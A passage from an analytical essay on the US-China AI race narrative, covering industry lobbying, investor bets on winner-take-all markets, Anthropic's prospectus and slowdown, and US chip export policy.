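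Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's essay as an example of the race narrative, though most of it argues that nobody should win outright. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it came out days after a Meta model hacked another company. The timing was awkward because such incidents lead people to ask for slower releases. PPC Land noticed that the essay never mentions advertising, although Meta's quarterly advertising revenue of $59.36 billion pays for the computing power it describes.

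### The campaign against SB 1047

Companies and investors used the race narrative against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Transformer describes as the first US proposal to require AI companies to test the safety of powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had made the same case in an essay against safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

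The warning would be right only if testing delayed American models by more than their lead over Chinese ones, or drove away enough talent and investment to have the same effect. A company with a six-month lead that needed an extra month for testing would still release its model five months ahead. Repeated delays would not necessarily add up, because some engineers could train the next model while others tested the last. A smaller lead or much longer testing would make the warning more plausible.

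Estimates of how long regulation would delay AI companies are hard to find in the companies' arguments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but six months later Lehane still cited it as an example of the state rules that companies needed protection from. He wrote that such laws could be burdensome and undermine national security, but he did not estimate how many weeks of delay they would cause. The veto also doesn't show that the warning about China persuaded anyone, since the bill's opponents had other arguments.

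A testing rule that applies to every American laboratory slows them all, so none loses its place to another. Opponents lobbying against the rule therefore need a competitor who would not have to obey it, and China is the obvious candidate. Amadori and colleagues quote a critic who argues that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. If that critic is right, a common rule could make the race safer without changing who is ahead.

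The argument also predates SB 1047. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he told them that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to the AI Now Institute, industry lobbyists later used the idea of an arms race to oppose a federal data protection law and a 2022 package of antitrust reforms. Neither would have required anyone to test a frontier model. Since the industry has used the same warning against privacy, antitrust and safety testing rules, the warning probably has little to do with the details of any of them.

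### Money for elections

Since 2025, some of the same companies and investors have put money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a super PAC called Leading the Future that August. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and another to back state candidates who share its positions.

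Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group. In 2025 the group ran advertisements on Facebook and television telling viewers that America was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said a "patchwork" of state laws would let China pull ahead. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, Kelly claimed that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

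Economists could test Kelly's first claim, which is about the effects of regulation. The second casts doubt on people who favor regulation, which makes it harder for them to answer with evidence about those effects.

### What "When the chips are down" found

"When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines this pattern. It follows the race narrative from 2017 through the Biden and Trump administrations, and compares what technology companies, investors and foundations said about China with the policies they wanted. In the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the paper, Liu sets these statements beside contracts, donations and government appointments.

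They find that technology companies used the race to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, and that different groups had influence with the government at different times. Anthropic's views were close to the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips. Trump's appointees had closer ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Michael Kratsios, for example, had been a managing director at Scale before he became Trump's science adviser. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

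The history makes a good case that the narrative has been useful to the people who repeat it, but gives weaker evidence of how much difference the narrative made. Because it collects occasions when companies mentioned China, it cannot show how often they asked for the same policies without mentioning China, or whether officials would have agreed anyway. The Pentagon already wanted more AI, and most companies dislike regulation regardless of who their competitors are. Liu accepts that some advocates of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

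### Is it just self-interest?

Nvidia and Anthropic show why the race narrative alone cannot explain what companies want. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded Trump to lift a ban on selling China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden-era limits. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he argues that America is better off if China depends on American chips. Anthropic describes the same contest but wants China to have as few advanced chips as possible.

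Each company's conclusion suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese models. A cynic could predict both positions from these interests alone, but each also follows from a coherent theory. If AI will soon improve itself, access to chips will determine who reaches that point first, and selling them to a rival is reckless. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did, it may matter more whose hardware everybody uses. People who believe the first theory are more likely to start an AI laboratory, and people who run a chip company have an incentive to believe the second.

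It helps to ask who held the belief before it was profitable. Yudkowsky had no product to sell in 2008, when he was arguing that one AI project might pull ahead of the others. Aschenbrenner published his forecasts before he opened his hedge fund. The fund shows that he is willing to bet on a huge expansion of AI, but its investments in chips and energy could pay off whether or not America beats China.

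Zuckerberg's record gives more reason to question his motives. Two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, he jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind about China for good reasons, but he gave the warning when Facebook needed an argument against regulation.

Altman's statements about China have been fairly consistent since 2017, while his position on regulation has moved. He told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute calls a minor safety provision. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senators from both parties at that hearing were already talking about beating China. If Altman believed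 in the race throughout, that belief alone cannot explain why he became less keen on regulation.

Some believers would also deny that profit and sincerity conflict. Tegmark describes a group within the AI safety community who think superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own side to build it first. Someone who sincerely thinks this will see their employer's success as good for the world, so evidence that they profit from the belief would not show that they are pretending to hold it.

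Statements that could hurt a company's own business are better evidence that its leaders believe what they say. Amodei argued in his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should avoid using AI in ways that make them resemble their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic could lose government work over that position, and The Decoder notes that the company had a $200 million Pentagon contract. The slowdown he has called for more recently would restrict Anthropic too. Critics reply that the company stokes fear to limit competition, which is possible, since rules that are expensive to follow can protect established companies. Zuckerberg's opposition to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models is a smaller example. Banning them would remove competitors to the open models Meta plans to release, although it might also make Meta's models easier to restrict.

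Companies' private statements would be even more informative. If OpenAI or Meta had estimated how long a testing rule would delay a release, and had found that the delay would eliminate America's lead, its public warnings would deserve much more weight. If a company's engineers expected to lose only a week while its lobbyists told senators that China would win, the warning would be a lobbying tactic. Researchers could also compare what a company tells Washington with what it tells Brussels, where helping America beat China is a less useful argument. If the company wants the same exemptions in both places but mentions the race in only one, the race is probably not why it wants them.

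## Why do investors bet as if a few firms will take everything?

An investor can put a great deal of money into AI without being convinced that one company will win, because even a modest chance at a large enough prize can justify the cost. Anthropic predicted in a 2023 pitch deck, when it was a challenger looking for money, that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. Executives at larger companies have usually made a weaker claim that doesn't depend on a single company winning. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk for the company than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being too slow would be worse.

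### Why the market might concentrate

A company pays once to train a model, no matter how many customers use it. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on training. The one with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while the one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, so smaller companies struggle to keep up. But several large companies can survive if the market is big enough for all of them to recover their costs.

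AI also costs more to deliver than most software. Every answer uses chips and electricity, so costs rise with sales, and developers have to pay for training again whenever a better model appears. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus for Anthropic's first public share sale, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal nearly twelve years of revenue. Very few newcomers could sign contracts of that size, which protects Anthropic from competition, but Anthropic has to pay for the computing power even if its prices fall.

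A leading company can also gain an advantage from its users. Their questions and complaints help it find its model's weaknesses, and a better model attracts more users. The benefit shrinks when new users mostly ask what earlier users asked, or when rivals can train their own models on the leader's answers.

Customers may also find it expensive to switch models. A bank that has built its software around one model, trained its staff to use it and finished its security checks probably won't move to a rival that does slightly better on a test. If many customers are in this position, a company whose model is the best for only a short time could keep its lead in sales for much longer.

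The strongest reason to expect concentration is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop". A company whose models greatly speed up its own research could pull away from all its rivals, whereas scale and switching costs alone could leave several large companies sharing the market. Mowshowitz reads closing the loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

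### Why a small chance is enough

Venture capital funds depend on a few huge successes. If a fund puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups, and nine fail completely while the tenth returns thirty times the investment, the fund turns $100 million into $300 million. Missing the tenth company would have cost it far more than the nine failures did. Venture investors therefore look for companies that could become enormous. This gives founders a strong incentive to describe their markets as winner-take-all, so their pitch decks are rather poor evidence of what they believe.

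Fear of missing out can push investors further. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, demand was so intense that people worried about financial misconduct by those trying to profit from it.

Large technology companies face a different calculation, because they are spending on data centres rather than buying small stakes. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on building, makes profits worth $1 trillion if the market turns out to be winner-take-all, and gets nothing back otherwise. A 10% chance of $1 trillion is worth $100 billion on average, so building is worthwhile if the chance of a winner-take-all market is above 10%, and a chief executive who is 85% sure that AI will not have a single winner should still build.

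This assumes the company would certainly win. If five equally good companies build, each has a one in five chance of the prize, so building pays only if *p* is above 50%. At a *p* of 30%, a lone builder would expect to gain $200 billion. Five builders would each expect to lose $40 billion, and together they would spend $500 billion for a prize worth $300 billion on average.

Five overconfident companies might all build on those odds, though five well-informed ones would not. A company that gives itself a 40% chance of beating its rivals only needs *p* to be above 25%. All five can believe this about themselves, even though their chances add up to 200%.

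A company may also be protecting an existing business. Suppose that business is worth $500 billion and a rival's victory would destroy it. Winning is then worth $1.5 trillion more than losing, and the threshold for five equal builders falls from 50% to about 33%. This may be why underinvesting worries Google and Meta so much, since both have large advertising businesses that a rival's AI could damage. They could probably also rent out or find other uses for some surplus data centres, so overbuilding would waste less than the full $100 billion.

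### What share prices can reveal

In *Anthropic*, a June 2026 note for investors from the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) asked what the company's forthcoming prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI's most recent valuation at the time was $852 billion. These valuations are compatible with very different beliefs about the market. Investors might expect the two companies to share it, each worth about $900 billion, or they might give each company an even chance of becoming worth $1.8 trillion while the other becomes worthless.

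How the two prices move would be more informative. If only one company can win, good news about Anthropic should make OpenAI less valuable, whereas if both can prosper, good news about demand for AI should raise both. The comparison is difficult because OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expected OpenAI to list in 2027, after SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June 2026.

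Many investors don't try to pick a winner. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called a winner-take-all market unlikely because most large institutions would in effect buy shares in all the big AI companies. But that is a prediction about where investors' money will go, and one company could still end up with most of the customers. An investor can buy shares in every company while firmly believing that only one will win, because they don't know which it will be.

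### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner named his hedge fund after his essays, *Situational Awareness*. Goldman's profile of him in *Fortune* (2025) put the fund at $1.5 billion that October.

Aschenbrenner thinks a small lead in AI could be decisive, but at first he bet little on who would have it. His largest disclosed holding in early 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. He also owned shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and the cryptocurrency miner Cipher Mining. Fortune (2026) inferred that he expected electricity and computing capacity to be the bottlenecks. He was betting more on the size of the AI race than on its winner, since a power company gets paid whichever laboratory buys its electricity.

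The fund's next filing listed $13.68 billion of positions, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). Of this, $8.46 billion was in put options on chip companies, which gain value when those companies' share prices fall. The $8.46 billion is the value of the shares the options covered, and the fund would have paid much less for the options.

Fortune (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that by July the fund had grown to $45 billion and was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. Borrowing magnifies gains and losses. If an investor buys shares with $1 of capital and $3 of borrowed money, a 25% fall wipes out the whole dollar. That month, traders worried that spending on AI infrastructure was not bringing clear returns, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30%.

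Banks then made margin calls, demanding more money to back the loans, and the fund had to sell. Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of its public stock bets. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) reported in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that the US financial regulator had asked major banks for information about the fund's trading. They noted that such an inquiry can end without any action.

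Aschenbrenner gave investors the results in a letter dated 24 November. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. These figures imply that an investment made in January had grown more than fivefold by the end of June, but someone who joined then had lost almost two-thirds of their money by the end of September. The results do not include October, when AI shares fell again, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

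*Nicht schon wieder* (Klotter, 2026) reports that the fund lost 92% of its value in 2026 and had only nine disclosed positions left. The 92% probably describes the fall in its disclosed holdings, most of which it had sold to Citadel. Investors could not have lost that much, because the fund was up 88.5% for the year by September.

The letter comes closer to a winner-take-all bet than the early holdings did. Aschenbrenner expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and thinks most of today's companies will lose their value on the way. He favors Anthropic and robotics, and expects Nvidia to decline. But he told investors he might reduce the fund's exposure to Anthropic, its largest private investment before Anthropic went public.

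The fund's results are little evidence of whether he is right about 2028, but they show a weakness in the simple investment calculation, which assumes that a builder can survive being wrong or early. Aschenbrenner could turn out to be right about superintelligence and still have lost everything in July 2026. He has since stopped borrowing, and wrote that the fund would accept volatility but never "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong". He may borrow again at lower levels, and Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* describes plans to rebuild the fund that include more borrowing.

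### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. US law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks, and these warnings fill about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages, by the count in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The company warns that widely used AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". The company describes this as a danger to society, though a pitch deck might have presented something similar as an opportunity.

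Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic also gives a familiar warning about regulation in the prospectus, that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster.

The confident pitch of 2023 and the cautious prospectus are compatible, since a market can have an uncatchable leader that isn't Anthropic. Neither is a reliable guide to what Anthropic's executives expect in private, because founders write pitches to attract money, and lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to make it harder for disappointed shareholders to sue.

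Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by its rising valuation. The operating loss was $693 million, and by the company's own adjusted measure it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that Anthropic earned more in interest on its cash than it lost on operations. Anthropic is growing very fast but does not yet earn the profits of a company that has captured its market, so shareholders are paying mostly for what they expect it to earn later.

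Some of that later profit may go to other companies. *The Register*, in a passage that Tsai quotes, notes that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on companies that also compete with it. These suppliers can earn money from Anthropic's success while building rival models, and they may be able to raise their prices if Anthropic has no alternative supplier.

### Are customers behaving as though there will be one winner?

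The leader has already changed. OpenAI started the boom with ChatGPT, but by June 2026 Axios put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Axios also warned that this lead could be brief, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the third quarter. Mowshowitz calls this disappointing by the company's standards and thinks the company struggled against OpenAI and others, partly because customers disliked some of its models.

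If switching costs were high enough to lock customers in, OpenAI should have kept its early lead more easily, and a few unpopular models should have hurt Anthropic less. Customers may only now be settling in, and whoever leads in 2026 may keep them, though investors could have said the same about ChatGPT's early users.

Anthropic's contracts also make it easy for customers to buy less. Kedrosky reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, which exposes the company to falling prices for tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage. Unlike a customer who has already paid for a year, a business that pays by the token can move its work to another provider the next day.

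Revenue can rise even when prices fall. Anthropic's first-half revenue was more than thirteen times what it was a year earlier, so any price cuts were small compared with the growth in use. Revenue would be at risk if that growth slowed while competition kept pushing prices down.

Many businesses already use several models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes companies that buy expensive frontier models for complicated work and give routine tasks to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even American companies are moving more work to open-weight models because of the cost of frontier models. Some companies also run models on their own computers when the work involves valuable secrets.

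Price is only one attraction of open-weight models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users days after launching it, after someone found a way around its safeguards and this led to an export control shutdown. A company that had rebuilt its business around the model would have had serious problems. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded, so the episode gave businesses a good reason to keep a second supplier. Having one also makes it easier for them to leave the first.

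Cheap substitutes limit what a leading AI company can charge, even if they aren't as good as its best model. If open-weight models can do 80% of a customer's tasks adequately, the leader can charge a high price only for the remaining 20%, though those tasks might still be extremely valuable. For example, a model that could do most of a research department's work would be worth a great deal of money even if everyone used free models for email.

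The evidence so far fits a market with a few very large companies better than one with a single winner. Training is expensive enough to keep most firms out, but customers switch providers too often for any leader's position to be secure. Recursive self-improvement could change this by making the best model so much better that cheaper ones can no longer compete. Investors who expect that to happen soon will see current market shares as weak evidence against a single winner.

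### How losses could spread

A losing bet on AI can hurt companies other than the one that made it, partly because of what Axios calls "Big AI's circular economy". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports a sale and can seem to be doing well, but if the AI company gets into trouble, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

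Lenders have reason to doubt the argument that a 10% chance of winning is enough. A shareholder in the winning company gets part of the $1 trillion, but a bondholder gets only the agreed interest. If the company loses and cannot repay, the bondholder may lose most of the loan. Lending therefore makes sense only if the borrower can probably repay without winning, as a large cloud company might from its other businesses. A borrower whose only income comes from AI is far riskier. In the five-company example, at least four must fail to win, and each will have borrowed based on its own plans.

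### Do investors punish a slowdown?

An investor who thinks a small lead decides everything should sell shares in a company that deliberately slows down. Anthropic provided an early test on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He also delayed the main training of Anthropic's next model from November until at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until safeguards against misuse improved.

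*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. A week earlier, they had fallen below their original sale price of $83. An 8% rise implies a previous price of about $91.50, so more than half of the recovery came before the announcement.

One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors like slowdowns, particularly when Amodei announced several things at once, including a proposal for laws that would make rivals wait 60 to 90 days. Some buyers may have expected those laws to keep Anthropic from having to slow down alone. Others may have thought a short delay was a small sacrifice to avoid a disaster, or may have been reacting to unrelated news. Comparing Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies over the same days would help separate these explanations.

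Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders would immediately punish any delay. Amodei called six weeks a lot in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If most investors had thought Anthropic was giving up its chance at a permanent lead, its shares should have dropped sharply.

Anthropic had been less willing to act alone a month earlier. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as a promise to let outside evaluators into the company, but to slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei calls the new measures experiments and has not made them permanent. Longer delays might get a different reaction, especially if a competitor released a much better model in the meantime.

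Shareholders who disliked a delay could do little about it except sell. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This gives Amodei more freedom to slow down than most chief executives have. The $800 billion of computing commitments may constrain him more than shareholders do. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models during a delay, but it has to find enough customers for those models to pay for the computing.

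## How has US policy defined winning?

American officials have promised to win in AI since at least 2021, but they have not agreed on what winning means. Some have wanted to reach AGI first, some have wanted the stronger military, and others have wanted the rest of the world to run on American chips and models. A government can want all three, but these goals lead to conflicting chip policies. It makes little sense to sell China chips if the aim is to stop it from building AGI first, or to withhold them if the aim is to have everyone use American technology.

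### Military readiness, 2021 to 2024

In its 2021 report, Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI mostly wanted a military that could use AI. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition" that was sharpening the rivalry with China. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and feared cyberattacks and cheap drones that enemies could turn into smart weapons.

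Schmidt and Work did not expect anyone to monopolise the technology. They described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", although they worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs. They also wanted to limit the contest, with the United States racing alongside its partners on projects such as vaccines. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected the country with the most "resilient and productive economic base" to be best placed for world leadership, an argument that does not involve AGI.

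The export controls of October 2022 also had a military purpose. Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade, and said he wanted to protect America's advantages in them (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave narrower reasons for "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing". The bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, argued that China was using such computers to plan military operations, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and watch its own citizens. It mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its case did not depend on what would happen if China succeeded.

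Those reasons were enough to justify a broad ban. The bureau argued that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military research, which makes it hard for an American exporter to know where a chip will end up. It therefore required a licence for every sale of the listed chips to China and reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial". The rule is weak evidence of what its designers privately believed, because the bureau had to justify it on national security and foreign policy grounds. A forecast about AGI would have been harder to defend on those grounds than a list of weapons programmes.

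President Biden set out a wider goal two years later in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its three objectives were to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use powerful AI for national security, and to build international rules for it. Biden warned that without "responsible speed" the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". This is a milder warning than one about a permanent winner, because a country that has lost ground can usually regain it.

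Biden's methods were mild too. He ordered agencies to speed up visas for AI researchers, make it easier to build data centres and power lines, and protect American laboratories from spies. He also told the Commerce Department to run voluntary safety tests on models before companies released them. He wanted the United States to judge its success by its leadership in setting global norms as well as by the "preeminence" of its technology, so building a better model than China's would not be enough.

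### The call for an AGI project

Less than a month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made reaching AGI first a goal in its own right. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) proposes "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

To pay for this, the commission proposed that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The commission gave far less attention to what the United States would do with AGI once it had it.

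The commission proposed an effort like the Manhattan Project even though it thought America was already ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. The original project began largely because scientists feared that Germany might get the bomb first. A similar effort could still be sensible if a small lead is dangerous, but the commission would have needed to explain how large a lead was enough.

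Cleveland (2024) reported in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners had approved the whole report unanimously, and took this as a sign of "strong bipartisan consensus" on China. Members who vote for a report with 32 recommendations may not feel strongly about each of them. The commission only advises Congress, so its call to reach AGI first, the clearest official one, was never government policy.

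### Dominance through exports

The Trump White House defined winning in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It then explains what that means: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. This ecosystem includes chips, models and applications, along with the companies and governments that build on them.

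Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio make worldwide use of American technology the main goal. They want to export the "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American alliance, and warn that countries the United States fails to supply will turn to its rivals. They also keep the other two meanings of winning, since they want America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and to use AI more widely in its armed forces.

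America's AI Action Plan makes two arguments that would be strange coming from people who expected AGI to decide everything. It says that slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, is the main thing holding AI back. It also encourages American companies to release open-weight models because these could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". The Chinese army could download those models too, so a government that thought its best model would soon be a decisive weapon would probably not want companies to publish it.

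The plan's comparison with the space race is less helpful. It says the United States must win the AI race "just like we won the space race." Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had written in its *Final Report* that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". Burrows explains the difficulty in *Beyond the Space Race*. A moon landing is a clear finish, whereas AI development continues after every advance, and the advantage of being first may not last. This is a good objection to the metaphor but not to the whole plan, because a market can have a lasting leader without a finish line, as desktop computing did with Microsoft.

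Officials have continued to use all three definitions since then. The Pentagon set a military goal in January 2026, when it issued an AI strategy ordering the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. A Senate bill would set up a steering committee on AGI to study how adversaries might use the technology and develop ways to counter that use, with a report due to the defence committees by 31 January 2027. The bill treats AGI as a serious threat without assuming that the first country to build it wins. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Transformer, raised a concern much like the Action Plan's when he wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

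### Why one goal means withholding chips and another means selling them

Training and running advanced AI takes enormous numbers of chips. Suppose selling good ones to China would let it build AGI six months after the United States instead of two years after. Someone who thinks the first country with AGI needs a year to turn it into lasting control would see the sale as a catastrophe that no amount of revenue for Nvidia could make up for, because America would no longer have that year.

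Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, like electricity, will reason that American companies might lose some customers because of the lost eighteen months, but that each chip Nvidia sells in China takes a sale from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch later, and Huawei will have less money to improve its own chips.

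The disagreement therefore depends heavily on when AGI will arrive. Refusing to sell chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers a large group of customers who can't buy elsewhere. If AGI is three years away, those chipmakers probably won't catch up in time, and withholding chips is the better policy for a country trying to build AGI first. If AGI is fifteen years away, the ban could help create the strong Chinese chip industry that American officials feared.

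A military goal usually supports withholding chips as well, but it leaves more room for compromise because defence officials do not have to treat every chip as a step towards the end of the race. They can assess how much a particular chip would help China design missiles or guide drones, and allow sales of those that would help very little.

The Action Plan calls for supplying American technology to allies while "denying our foreign adversaries" access to advanced computing. It proposes checking the location of exported chips and controlling more of the parts that go into chipmaking machines. The goal of spreading American technology supports selling chips to China only if officials also believe that China will otherwise build good chips of its own, and that Chinese developers who buy American ones will stay dependent on them. Selling the chips while withholding the machines would fit those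 beliefs quite well, since it would make Nvidia harder to replace.

Even people who agreed on the need to win have not known how far to cut technological ties with China. Schmidt, who had signed the 2021 warning about China, asked a year later whether the United States should cut 15 percent of those ties or 85 percent. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) quotes his question to show that the extent of the cuts was never settled.

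### The H20 and the H200

The first real test was Nvidia's H20, the chip that Jensen Huang persuaded Trump to let the company sell to China in 2025. It was not among Nvidia's best chips, but it was very good at inference, which means running a trained model.

The politics shifted quickly, according to Phenomenal World. In March 2025, when the administration was collecting suggestions for its AI strategy, no major technology company dared to propose giving China leading American AI hardware. That summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term sent Lutnick a letter calling the decision to sell "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI.

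The two sides defined winning differently. The letter aimed to preserve a lead, so it focused on what China's laboratories would gain, while Lutnick wanted customers and focused on what Chinese chipmakers would lose. Both may have been right about the effects they considered.

Lutnick's plan could work only if China bought the chips. Chinese officials were angry about the word "addicted", which recalled the opium that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century, and told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, the country's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Buyers have a good reason to look elsewhere when they hear that a seller hopes to make them dependent, even if its product is better.

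The H200 is a harder test because it is much more powerful and can train frontier models. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The following month the Commerce Department dropped its presumption of denial for chips of this kind and began reviewing export license applications case by case. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

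An administration that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would be very unlikely to approve the H200 sales. The sales fit the diffusion goal far better. But officials kept Blackwell back, which suggests they still wanted some lead in capability, and they had other motives for selling. The 25% share gives the government income from every approved sale. Some supporters of tougher controls thought the H20 decision could only be an attempt to win concessions in trade talks, where China had considerable leverage because it controls rare earths, metals that American defence companies need. The sales are therefore good evidence that the administration was not acting as if AGI would soon decide the race, but weaker evidence that it had a settled theory of diffusion.

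### What Biden's staff said in private, and what Trump's advisers rejected

Biden's public documents combined competition with safety and international rules, but his staff sounded more single-minded in private. The Axios reporters who found them blunt about China in January 2025 also wrote that their background interviews with Biden's top officials all "came back to China". Transformer quotes this passage and summarizes it as meaning that nothing else mattered.

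This makes the memorandum's third objective, about global norms, look less important than it did on paper. But reporters who ask about AI and national security are likely to hear a lot about China, and the officials were speaking anonymously in the last days of an administration that wanted credit for being tough. Sullivan later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the policy was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict. The two accounts are compatible if Biden's team saw diplomacy as a way to make competition less dangerous rather than as an alternative to it.

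Trump's advisers have been more open about doubting that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He and Sacks nevertheless worked for an administration whose AI strategy had "Winning the Race" on its cover. Sacks reconciled these doubts with the race by defining winning as the world running "on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He would also rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than push China to make its own.

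The word "race" was still useful in policy arguments that didn't depend on AGI. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sacks argued that the model showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. He complained that the order had held American companies back with no regard for whether China would do the same. That argument requires only a close competitor and burdensome rules, so it would apply equally well to other industries, such as cars.

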